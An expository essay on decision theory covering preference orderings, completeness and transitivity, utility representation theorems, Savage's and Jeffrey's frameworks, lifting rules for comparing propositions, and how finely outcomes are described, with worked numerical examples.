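# Axiomatising one agent's preferences: what they rank, whether they are complete, and how they change

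## What a preference ordering is and what its axioms say

In decision theory, a preference ordering formally records how one agent compares the things it cares about. For each pair of options X and Y, it records whether the agent regards X as at least as good as Y. Axioms are general conditions on these judgements, for example that the agent never ranks X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Anyone who models an agent this way has to decide what the ordering ranks, which axioms it obeys and what happens when it changes.

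Economists once treated pleasure as basic and derived preference from it, so that a person preferred X because X gave more pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), this changed with Vilfredo Pareto, who argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. Rankings then became the basic notion, and economists later reintroduced numbers to describe them.

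The basic relation is weak preference, written X ≽ Y and read "X is at least as good as Y, according to the agent". For example, someone looking for a flat might care only about rent and commute, and count one flat as at least as good as another exactly when its rent is no higher and its commute is no longer. Flat X costs 900 euros a month and is 20 minutes from work. Flat Y costs 1,000 euros and is 30 minutes away. Flat Z costs 700 euros and is 50 minutes away.

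The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, because X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. If Y's rent fell to 900 euros and its commute to 20 minutes, weak preference would hold in both directions and the agent would be indifferent, written X ∼ Y. Weak preference holds in neither direction between X and Z, since X is closer and Z is cheaper, so the agent has a preferential gap between them.

A gap differs from indifference, although in both cases the agent strictly prefers neither option. If the agent is indifferent between two flats, then given transitivity (defined next), both must compare in the same way with any third flat. This need not hold for gaps. The flat-hunter has a gap between X and Z and another between Z and Y, but still prefers X to Y.

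The rest of the discussion relies mainly on two axioms. Completeness requires that X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X for every pair of options. Transitivity requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Neither implies the other. The flat-hunter's rule, which *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) calls the unanimity rule, is transitive but incomplete. Majority rule is complete but can violate transitivity. Suppose an agent has three criteria, which rank three options from best to worst as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two of the three criteria put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a, so majority rule ranks every pair but the rankings form a cycle.

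Transitivity can also fail when small differences add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classic example of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the last. Nobody can taste a single grain, so the drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth.

Different combinations of properties have different names. All four kinds of order below are transitive and reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself).

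| Kind of order | Ties between different options? | Gaps? | Number of such orders on three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preorder | Possible | Possible | 29 |
| Partial order | No | Possible | 19 |
| Weak order | Possible | No | 13 |
| Linear order | No | No | 6 |

What economists usually call a rational preference relation is a weak order, and an incomplete ordering is a preorder that leaves some pairs of options unranked. People often loosely call the first a "total order" and the second a "partial order". Strictly speaking, in a partial order or a total order (also called a linear order), X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X can both hold only if X and Y are the same option, so the preferences of an agent who is indifferent between two brands of salt are neither.

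### From an ordering to numbers

A representation theorem shows that preferences obey certain axioms exactly when numbers can describe them in a stated way. As Dean explains in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, utility is unobservable, so a claim that someone maximises it is hard to test directly, but the theorem turns the claim into conditions that an observer can check. Such theorems usually come with a uniqueness result, which specifies how much the numbers can vary while still describing the same preferences in that way.

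In the simplest case, a utility function u assigns each option a number so that X ≽ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y). On a finite set, a relation has such a function if and only if it is complete and transitive. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* proves the harder direction, that completeness and transitivity are sufficient, by defining u(X) as the number of options that X is at least as good as, counting X itself. For the ranking a ≻ b ∼ c ≻ d, this gives 4, 3, 3 and 1. If X ≽ Y, transitivity makes X at least as good as every option that Y is at least as good as, so the counts follow the ranking.

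Any other numbers in the same order would represent the ranking equally well. Osborne and Rubinstein represent the same ranking with 5, −1, −1 and −17. These utilities are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters. Dean notes that it is pointless to test whether one snack has twice the utility of another, because if any utility function fits the choices, some fitting function makes the claim true and another makes it false.

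The method fails when the ordering has gaps. The counting formula assigns 2 to X and 1 to both Y and Z, which would mean that the flat-hunter is indifferent between Y and Z and strictly prefers X to Z. Neither is true. No other assignment would work, because one of any two numbers is always at least as great as the other, so representing an incomplete ordering requires more than one function.

Infinite sets bring a different trouble. Consider points (x₁, x₂) on the plane and an agent with lexicographic preferences, who ranks them as a dictionary ranks words: a higher first coordinate always wins, and the second coordinate only breaks ties. The relation is complete and transitive. It has no utility function, a result that Osborne and Rubinstein credit to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, proves it in a few lines:

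1. Suppose u represents the ordering. For every real number a, the agent prefers (a, 2) to (a, 1), so u(a, 1) and u(a, 2) mark the ends of an interval of positive length.
2. If b is greater than a, then (b, 1) beats (a, 2), so the interval for b lies wholly above the interval for a. No two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a rational number, and since the intervals do not overlap, each real number a gets a different one.
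4. But there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many rationals, so this is impossible.

Lexicographic preferences can be represented by a utility function when there are finitely many options, but not on the whole plane. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema-goer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. With 40 rows of 50 seats, the function 50 × row − column + 1 represents these preferences. To guarantee a utility function on the plane, modellers usually add a continuity axiom, which roughly means that if every option in a converging sequence is at least as good as a given option, so is the limit. Lexicographic preferences violate this axiom. The points (0.6, 0), (0.51, 0), (0.501, 0), … are all preferred to (0.5, 1), but their limit, (0.5, 0), is worse than (0.5, 1).

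### Lotteries and expected utility

Ordinal utility is of little use when outcomes depend on chance. If an agent prefers x₁ to x₂ and x₂ to x₃, that ranking does not determine whether it would give up a certain x₂ for a coin toss between x₁ and x₃. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern addressed this in 1944 by defining the ordering over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes.

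Lotteries can be mixed. In an example from *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), p gives the three outcomes probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0) and q gives them (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). A 60 per cent chance of p and a 40 per cent chance of q then amounts to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Treating the two-stage gamble as the same object as the one-stage gamble already assumes that the agent cares only about which outcome it ends up with and can do the multiplication.

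The theorem, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* states it for a finite set of outcomes, has these axioms, for all lotteries p, q and r:

- **Ordering.** The relation ≽ over lotteries is complete and transitive.
- **Continuity.** If p ≻ q ≻ r, there are probabilities a and b, strictly between 0 and 1, such that ap + (1 − a)r ≻ q ≻ bp + (1 − b)r. No lottery is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it always tips the balance.
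- **Independence.** For every a greater than 0 and at most 1, p ≽ q if and only if ap + (1 − a)r ≽ aq + (1 − a)r. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking alone.

A relation satisfies all of these axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that p ≽ q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least that of q. The expected utility of p is the sum of p(x)u(x) over all outcomes x. Any other function that represents the relation in this way has the form cu + d, with c positive. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, give a proof in Isabelle, a program that checks every step.

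The proof also shows how to assign the utilities. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, continuity implies that there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is p. By independence, the agent can replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, so every lottery is equivalent to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. If x₂ has utility 0.7, the mixture (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is equivalent to a gamble with a 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.71 chance of the best outcome, so the agent slightly prefers the mixture to a certain x₂.

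Multiplying these utilities by 100 and adding 20 gives 120, 90 and 20, and changes no preference. Taking square roots of the original utilities keeps the outcomes in the same order but changes a preference. x₂ now has a utility of about 0.84 and the mixture an expected utility of about 0.75, so the certain outcome is preferred. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is cardinal in the sense that ratios between utility differences are meaningful. The gambles the agent would accept determine that x₂ lies seven tenths of the way from worst to best. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so "twice as much utility" is still meaningless.

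The numbers also do not measure satisfaction. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that ordinal utility indicates an option's place in a ranking and is not something people seek or accumulate. Much the same is true of cardinal utility. Option x₁ has more utility because the agent prefers it, so its utility cannot be the reason for the preference.

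### From an ordering to choices

A choice function starts from the other end. For each menu, the set of options available on one occasion, it gives the options the agent might choose. There is always at least one, and there may be several if the agent would be content with any of them. Two conditions express consistency across menus:

- **Alpha.** If the agent might choose X from a large menu, it might also choose X from any smaller menu that still contains X.
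- **Beta.** If the agent might choose either X or Y from a small menu, then on any larger menu it might choose X if and only if it might choose Y.

Suppose a group of friends would go to either of two restaurants within walking distance and then discover that they have a car. Under beta, they may keep both restaurants as options or drop both once they can drive further, but they may not keep one and drop the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest violates alpha. She takes the apple when offered an apple, an orange or nothing, but politely takes nothing when the apple is the last piece of fruit in the basket. Her behaviour is hardly irrational. One natural reply is that taking the last apple is a different option from taking an apple, in which case whether she violates alpha depends on how the options are described.

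Dean shows that, on a finite set of options, a choice function satisfies alpha and beta if and only if, for some utility function, the options chosen from every menu are those with the highest utility. In the underlying ordering, X ≽ Y when the agent might choose X from a menu of just X and Y. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. If the ordering has gaps, a menu may have no best option, as when it contains only the flats X and Z and neither is at least as good as the other.

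### Three uses of the same axioms

An axiom can describe how agents behave, state a standard of rationality, or specify an agent that someone means to build. Hausman points out that a well-known textbook by Hal Varian presents its axioms as assumptions about people's preferences, while another by Andreu Mas-Colell and colleagues presents completeness and transitivity as axioms of rationality. The formulas are the same, but evidence against an axiom in one use may not count against it in another.

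People answering long questionnaires often violate transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein report on a 36-question survey in which about 1,300 people compared nine holiday packages, two at a time. Only 15 per cent gave answers with no violations. A quarter of respondents violated transitivity on a set of three packages in which two were identical except for the order in which their features were listed. These results do little to undermine transitivity as a standard, because people who learn of their intransitivities tend to be embarrassed and change their answers, which suggests that they accept the axiom and had made a mistake. Their embarrassment doesn't justify the axiom, and defenders of transitivity usually rely on money pumps, which are series of offers that lead an agent to pay for what it could have kept for free.

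Independence holds up less well. Osborne and Rubinstein also gave 7,932 students two choices. One was between a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The other was between an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain. Each option in the first choice is equivalent to a 25 per cent chance of getting the corresponding option in the second, and otherwise nothing, so independence requires the same preference in both. The most common pattern, at 44 per cent, was to choose the gamble on $4,000 in the first and the certain $3,000 in the second. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference implies that 0.2u(4,000) is greater than 0.25u(3,000), and the second implies that 0.8u(4,000) is less than u(3,000). Multiplying the first inequality by four shows that 0.8u(4,000) is greater than u(3,000), which contradicts the second. This is the Allais paradox, and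 it does not seem to be the result of carelessness. Osborne and Rubinstein say that they share the preferences of the 44 per cent and that nothing is wrong with people who have them.

Neither result settles much for someone building a decision system. Li writes the axioms in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so that they can serve as a specification for software. The designer still has to decide whether they want the behaviour that follows from the axioms. Independence is attractive because, together with the other axioms, it lets one number per outcome fix the ranking of every lottery. But a designer who wants a system to judge each plan by its worst possible result, however unlikely, has to give up both independence and continuity, even if every human obeys them.

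## Choosing what the ordering ranks: whole worlds or observable parts

Before writing X ≽ Y, a modeller has to decide what X and Y stand for. This was easy with the flats, because the flat-hunter cared only about rent and commute and could look both up. But someone who cares whether a river is clean sees only test results and news reports, not the condition of the river itself. Her ordering could rank conditions of the river or the results and reports she sees, and these two rankings can conflict.

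Decision theorists have used at least five kinds of object:

| Object | Example | What the agent must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle of goods | Three crates of bricks and a load of wood | Foresee what she will do with the goods |
| Act (Savage) | A stroll that is pleasant if it stays dry and miserable if it rains | Compare every assignment of consequences to states, including impossible ones |
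| Proposition (Jeffrey) | "It rains on Saturday" | Compare all the propositions she thinks possible and give them probabilities, her own acts included |
| Possible world | A complete description of how things are | Compare descriptions too long for anyone to read |
| History | A complete description of how things go over time | Do the same for every possible course of events |

Economists commonly rank bundles, which they write as lists of quantities. But people want goods for what they can do with them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Whether someone prefers wood to bricks depends on whether she means to heat a house or build one. Economists have tried to account for this by adding a "household production function", which specifies what a household gets out of its goods, but these functions are very hard to determine. So even a ranking of bundles tends to depend partly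 on beliefs.

### Savage's acts and small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage kept beliefs and desires apart by building the objects of preference, called acts, from states and consequences. States are features of the world that the agent is uncertain about and cannot control. Consequences are whatever may happen to the person, and Savage (1972) suggested in *Foundations of Statistics* calling them "states of the person". An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Two acts that have the same consequence in every state count as the same act.

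In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The numbers in brackets are illustrative utilities.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet (10) | No omelet, five good eggs wasted (0) |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted (7) | Five-egg omelet (8) |

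If the egg is good with probability 0.9, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 9, using the saucer 8.8 and throwing it away 7.1. If the probability is 0.8, using the saucer has the highest expected utility at 8.6, compared with 8 for the bowl and 7.2 for throwing the egg away.

Savage's theorem runs in the opposite direction, from preferences to numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that if an agent's ranking of acts satisfies his axioms, it is a ranking by expected utility. The ranking fixes a unique probability function over the states, and the utility function except for its zero and unit. Beliefs can be inferred from bets because someone who would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails presumably thinks heads more likely.

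Savage's proof requires the agent to rank every act, meaning every function from states to consequences. The omelet problem has two states and six consequences, so there are 36 acts, of which the cook can perform three. Six of the 36 are constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state. One of these produces a good six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. Savage needs constant acts to derive a ranking of consequences from the ranking of acts. One consequence ranks above another if the agent prefers having the first in every state to having the second in every state. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, object that the cook has to take a miracle seriously enough to rank it alongside his real options, which requires more than imagining it.

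Describing the consequences more carefully makes this worse. Savage also assumes that the ranking of consequences is the same in every state. That is false of drinking lemonade and drinking cocoa, since lemonade is better on hot days, so the modeller has to put the weather into the consequence. But then the agent must also rank an act that gives her "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. The more detailed the consequences, the more plausible the assumption and the stranger the acts. (Letting utility vary with the state avoids this, but makes it harder to infer beliefs from choices.)

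Gaifman and Liu show that much of the ranking of nonsensical acts, which some philosophers consider a harmless idealisation, is unnecessary. They replace the full set of constant acts with two, which the agent must not rank as equally good. They can then assign a utility to every consequence that some act produces in an event the agent does not rule out, and expected utility still determines the ranking of all acts with finitely many consequences. They keep Savage's assumption that the agent can cut and paste acts, taking one act's consequences in some states and another's in the rest. Cutting and pasting the cook's three real acts gives nine, and in all nine each consequence occurs in a state where it is possible. The two constant acts could then be unrelated to eggs, such as winning ten euros and winning nothing. The result does not cover acts with infinitely many consequences, but it is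 hard to think of a practical decision that needs them.

Savage treated a whole plan as a single choice, including what to have for breakfast if the omelet fails, on the principle "Look before you leap". Taken to its limit, the principle would require a person to decide now, in complete detail, how to live the rest of his life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought that people could not plan even a picnic this way. He therefore confined the theory to small worlds, which are artificially simplified versions of a decision in which the agent can consider every contingency in advance. He could give no general rule for choosing a small world and left it to judgement and experience.

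Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, connects the restriction with how people become consistent. They make snap judgements, check them against each other and revise them, as Savage did when he found that his answers to the Allais problem violated his axioms. People can finish this process for a game, which Binmore counts as a small world almost by definition, but not for science, because nobody can guess which possibilities later researchers will have to consider. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that people construct their small worlds, and that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, sometimes a poor one, between a decision and a gamble in a game of chance.

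### Jeffrey's propositions

Savage's framework also needs states that do not depend on what the agent does. Savage illustrates his "sure-thing principle" with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win. The businessman concludes that he should buy it even though he doesn't know who will win. This is good reasoning as long as the purchase has no bearing on the election.

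Dominance reasoning fails for a smoker deciding whether to quit. Suppose she values a long life at 10 and a short one at 0, and smoking adds 1 to either. Then smoking is better whether her life is long or short. But if her chance of a long life is 0.6 if she smokes and 0.8 if she quits, smoking is worth 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 1 = 7 and quitting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Savage would have to choose different states, such as the ways her body might be disposed to react to smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is awkward for a theory meant to derive beliefs from preferences, because the modeller has to know in advance which states the agent considers independent of her acts.

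The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided the problem in 1965 by ranking propositions. A proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and acts are simply propositions that the agent can make true. With finitely many worlds, the value of a proposition X is

V(X) = Σ P(w given X) × u(w),

where the sum runs over all worlds w. In words, the value of X is the average utility of the worlds in which X is true, weighted by how likely each of them is if X is true. Since the probabilities are conditional on X, the smoker can describe her problem just as she sees it, and the formula gives the 7 and 8 above.

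The agent can divide X into any set of mutually exclusive cases and average their values, instead of summing over complete worlds. Jeffrey's representation theorem assumes that there is no finest division, because the agent can always split a case again by the result of another coin toss.

The agent ranks only propositions to which she gives a probability above zero, so she never has to compare outcomes she considers impossible. The theory's characteristic axiom, averaging, seems hard to deny. It requires that if two propositions cannot both be true, the value of "one or the other" lies between their values. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 0, "A or B" might be worth 7 but never 12.

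Other parts of the theory are harder to accept. The agent needs a complete ranking of a very rich set of propositions, closed under "and", "or" and "not" except that it leaves out the impossible ones. Jeffrey also uses a technical axiom, impartiality, to help determine the agent's probabilities, and he admitted, "The axiom is there because we need it". Since acts are propositions, the agent also has to assign probabilities to her own acts while she is still deciding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi objected that such probabilities make no sense, and James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz disagreed. The essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts these probabilities in Jeffrey's favour, because an agent's acts are part of the world and it would be odd if she could have beliefs about everything except what she will do.

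### Ranking the river or ranking the report

In Jeffrey's formula, everything the agent values enters through u, the utility of complete worlds. Because the worlds are complete, a ranking of them can reflect anything the agent cares about. If the agent cares how things came about as well as how they end up, the modeller can treat each world as a whole history. For example, a river that was clean all year and one that somebody cleaned up on 31 December end the year in the same condition, but an agent may prefer one history to the other.

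The drawback is the number of histories. If they differ only in whether the river is clean or dirty on each of 30 days, there are already more than a billion. In practice, "complete" usually means complete for the purpose at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to rank smaller alternatives, which cover only the aspects under consideration, not every aspect someone might have considered. This is close to Savage's use of small worlds.

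However, shrinking the worlds does not make them observable. A model might have only two worlds, one where the river is clean and one where it is dirty. The agent values the clean river at 10 and the dirty one at 0, but she sees only a report of "clean" or "dirty". If the river is clean with probability 0.9 after a "clean" report and 0.1 after a "dirty" one, Jeffrey's formula gives the reports values of 9 and 1.

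Now suppose someone corrupts the reporting, so that the probability of a clean river becomes 0.3 after a "clean" report and 0.5 after a "dirty" one. The agent still values a clean river at 10 and a dirty one at 0, so the reports are now worth 3 and 5. If she knows about the corruption, she prefers the "dirty" report. A modeller whose ordering ranked only reports would have to record this as a reversal of her preferences.

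The corruption need not show up in the reports themselves. Suppose 40 per cent of reports are "clean", both before and after the corruption. The overall probability that the river is clean was 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 before the corruption and is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.42 afterwards. Only the connection between the reports and the river has changed, and nobody can detect that without another way of checking the river.

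The opposite mistake is to give the agent a fixed preference for "clean" reports. This works while the reports are reliable, but she will keep seeking them after they have become bad news. It also gives her a reason to forge them. In Jeffrey's framework, "the report says clean" and "the report says clean because I forged it" are different propositions. If forging the report has no effect on the river and does not depend on its condition, the second is worth only 4.2, the river's average value to her.

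Beliefs affect a ranking in the same way when it uses no numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes a house-buyer, Alice, who compares houses first by cost, then by quality and finally by neighbourhood. If two houses are both cheap and badly built, she prefers the one in the better neighbourhood. If she cannot find out how well the houses are built, her priorities alone may not rank them, and her preference will depend on what she believes about their quality.

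### When a ranking of observables needs no beliefs

Sometimes the agent can rank what she observes without estimating how likely the hidden possibilities are. Divide each world into an observable part o and a hidden part h, so that its utility is u(o, h). Two conditions are jointly sufficient:

- **Separability.** The agent ranks the observables in the same way for every fixed value of the hidden part.
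- **Probabilistic independence.** Each value of the hidden part is equally likely whatever the agent observes, so that P(h given o) = P(h).

Under probabilistic independence, the difference in value between two observables o and o′ is the sum, over all h, of P(h) × [u(o, h) − u(o′, h)]. Separability means that the differences in square brackets are all positive, all negative or all zero, so changing the probabilities can change the size of the total but not its sign.

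Suppose the agent can see whether a river has a footpath but not whether its water is clean. A footpath adds 2 in either condition: the world is worth 12 with a footpath and 10 without one if the water is clean, and 2 and 0 if it is dirty. If the water is equally likely to be clean with or without a footpath, having the footpath is better by 2, whatever the probability of clean water.

This no longer holds if independence fails. Suppose that walkers pollute the water, so that it is clean with probability 0.5 if there is a footpath and 0.9 if there isn't. As in the smoker example, the agent would rather have the footpath for any given condition of the water, but the river is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 7 with a footpath and 9 without one.

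Independence can hold without separability. Suppose a jetty for swimmers replaces the footpath. It raises the value of a clean river from 10 to 12 but lowers the value of a dirty one from 0 to −3, because swimmers fall ill. The jetty is an improvement if and only if the probability that the water is clean is above 0.6. At 0.8, the river is worth 9 with the jetty and 8 without it. At 0.5, it is worth 4.5 with the jetty and 5 without it.

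The river reports satisfy separability trivially, because for any given condition of the river, the agent does not care which report she receives. If the reports were also independent of the river's condition, both would be worth 4.2 and she would be indifferent between them. She prefers one report to the other only because they depend on the river's condition, which is why corrupting the reports could reverse her preference.

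Even when both conditions hold, the ranking still depends on the agent's belief that the hidden part is independent of what she observes. She can do without that belief only if every world with one observable is at least as good as every world with the other. For example, if the footpath were worth 20 instead of 2, a dirty river with a footpath would be better than a clean river without one, so no probabilities could reverse the ranking.

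Separability is also too weak to let the modeller score each feature and add up the scores. A footpath might add 2 when the river is clean and 1 when it is dirty, so it is always an improvement but has no single score.

### Preferring a dog to a cat

The two river reports exclude each other, but people often compare things they could have together. Someone may say she prefers having a dog to having a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three readings of this. She may prefer a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog. If she already has a cat, she may mean she would like a dog as well. If she already has a dog, she may mean she doesn't want a cat too.

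These readings can conflict. Suppose she values having only a dog at 6, only a cat at 5, neither at 3 and both at 1, because the animals would fight. On the first reading she prefers a dog to a cat, but if she already has a cat, she does not want to add a dog. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, whose 1963 book helped found the logic of preference, adopted the first reading. On his account, someone who prefers dogs would rather lose the cat than the dog if they have both, and would rather get just a dog than just a cat if they have neither.

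We can also compare "I have a dog" and "I have a cat" directly, as sets of worlds. The first set contains worlds worth 6 and 1, the second contains worlds worth 5 and 1, and the world with both animals is in each set. A lifting rule turns a ranking of worlds into a ranking of such sets. Chang (2026), in *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, lists eighteen such rules. Five are below, with Jeffrey's formula for comparison.

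| Rule | X is at least as good as Y when… | Dog or cat? |
|---|---|---|
| All–all | every X-world is at least as good as every Y-world | Gap |
| Best (Hoare) | for every Y-world, some X-world is at least as good | Dog |
| Worst (Smyth) | every X-world is at least as good as some Y-world | Indifferent |
| Egli–Milner | the conditions for "best" and "worst" both hold | Dog |
| Some–some | some X-world is at least as good as some Y-world | Indifferent |
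| Jeffrey | V(X) is at least V(Y) | Depends on probabilities |

Jeffrey's formula can even rank the cat above the dog. If the probability that the agent has both animals is 0.6 given that she has a dog and 0.2 given that she has a cat, the dog is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 and the cat is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2.

Some rules do not even produce a preorder. Under the all–all rule, "I have a dog" is not at least as good as itself, because having both animals is worse than having only a dog. The some–some rule violates transitivity. If X contains one world worth 5, Y contains worlds worth 9 and 1, and Z contains one world worth 7, then X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, but X is not at least as good as Z. Chang proves that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary lifting rule preserves transitivity, or whether it preserves reflexivity.

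A rule turns every preorder of worlds into a preorder of propositions if it compares propositions by a fixed list of tests, with X at least as good as Y when X passes every test that Y passes. The best rule has one test for each world z, which a proposition passes if it contains a world at least as good as z.

Lifting can also create gaps when the ranking of worlds is complete. Chang uses a problem from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them. The other saves all 600 with probability one third and otherwise saves nobody. Worlds where more people are saved rank higher, so the ranking of worlds is complete. But the second programme's best world is better than the first's, and its worst world is worse, so the Egli–Milner rule leaves the two programmes incomparable.

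A different kind of gap arises when "I prefer a dog to a cat" means that a dog is better if everything else is equal. *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) represents preferences over classes of outcomes this way. Von Wright also required that a preference hold for each fixed value of everything else, which is a form of separability. Suppose an agent prefers a dog if she has a garden and a cat if she doesn't. Then neither preference holds in general, so she has a gap between the two pets even if she can rank every combination of pet and garden.

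In the disease problem, people tend to choose the certain programme when the description mentions survivors and the gamble when it mentions deaths. Chang suggests that the ranking of worlds stays the same while the lifting rule changes, with people comparing the worst worlds when they think about survival and the best worlds when they think about death. He then proves that no change in the ranking could have the same effect as changing the rule. The theorem covers rules that agree with the ranking of worlds when each proposition contains only one world. Let l and l′ be two such rules. If applying l to a new ranking R′ always gives the same preferences between propositions as applying l′ to the old ranking R, then R′ = R and l = l′. This is because both rules reproduce the ranking on single-world propositions, so the two rankings must be identical, and then the rules must be too.

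The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that lifting rules explain how people respond to the disease problem. Neither the best rule nor the worst rule uses the probability of one third, so each would give the same answer as before if the gamble had only one chance in a million of saving everyone. Real people are unlikely to respond that way. The theorem also depends on comparisons between single worlds. An observer who asks only about the two programmes could explain a switch from the gamble to the certain programme without a change of rule, by supposing that the person still compares best worlds but now ranks 200 survivors above 600. To rule this out, the observer would have to ask whether the person prefers saving 600 people for certain to saving 200 for certain.

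## Deciding how finely to describe outcomes

After deciding what kind of thing the ordering ranks, a modeller must also decide when two outcomes count as the same. For example, a dinner guest might take an apple when there are several but politely leave the last one. Whether her choices are inconsistent depends on whether "she has an apple" is the same outcome in both cases.

### Choices that depend on the menu

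If having an apple counts as the same outcome on both menus, the guest violates alpha, the condition on shrinking menus, because she chooses the apple from {apple, orange, nothing} but nothing from {apple, nothing}. No ranking could produce both choices, because the first requires her to prefer the apple to nothing and the second requires the reverse.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss another example from the economist Amartya Sen. An acquaintance invites someone in for tea, and she prefers staying for tea to going home. If the acquaintance also offers cocaine, she goes home. This also violates alpha, because she chooses going home from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, where it is still available. Neither example violates beta, which applies only when the agent would be content with either of two options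 on the smaller menu. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms.

The guest follows a rule of politeness that forbids different things depending on the menu, whereas the visitor learns something from the menu. Suppose she values tea in a respectable house at 10, going home at 6 and tea in a house where people take cocaine at 0. If she is 95 per cent sure that the house is respectable, tea is worth 9.5 and she stays. Once her host mentions cocaine, tea is worth 0 and she leaves. Her belief about an unobserved feature of the house has changed, but her ranking of outcomes has not. This account also predicts that she would leave if she found out about the cocaine in some other way.

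For the guest, the modeller has to treat "an apple" and "the last apple" as different outcomes. Suppose an apple is worth 5 to her, an orange 4 and nothing 2, and that embarrassment lowers the value of the last piece of fruit by 4. The last apple is then worth only 1, so she takes the apple from the larger menu and nothing from the smaller one. Alpha no longer fails, because "the last apple" is not on the larger menu and alpha therefore does not apply to the pair.

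Baccelli and Mongin object that this saves alpha trivially. They think a good redescription should make the condition imply the puzzling choice, given the agent's other choices, and not merely allow it. Their example is someone who takes the middle one of three pieces of cake but the smaller one of two. One redescription labels the pieces by rank, so that she takes the second largest each time. Taken at face value, these labels meet the standard, although Baccelli and Mongin count this redescription as trivial too. The menu {largest, second largest} is part of the menu {largest, second largest, smallest}, so if she takes the second largest of three pieces, alpha requires her to take the second largest of two. But ranks leave out absolute size, so they cannot describe someone who politely leaves the largest piece unless it is big enough.

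### When every difference counts

Maurice, a character invented by the philosopher John Broome, prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle, which seems to expose him to a money pump. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, defends Maurice on the grounds that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. If staying at home counts as a different outcome in each case, he can rank all four outcomes without a cycle, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

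The trouble is that the same method works for someone with no defence at all. The modeller can split every option according to what it was compared with:

| Choice | Chosen outcome (utility 1) | Rejected outcome (utility 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home instead of Rome | Rome instead of home |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome instead of mountaineering | Mountaineering instead of Rome |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering instead of home | Home instead of mountaineering |

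No outcome occurs in more than one choice, so the choices cannot form a cycle, and the utilities give a complete and transitive ranking of all six outcomes. Of the eight ways to choose one option from each of three pairs, six are transitive and two are cycles before the split, and all eight satisfy transitivity after it. If the modeller labels each option with its whole menu, the method works for menus of any size and also removes every violation of alpha.

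Decision theorists noticed this when they tried to explain away the Allais paradox by distinguishing winning nothing with regret from winning nothing without it. Baccelli and Mongin quote Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that, without some constraint on how people interpret consequences, the theory becomes empty both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it.

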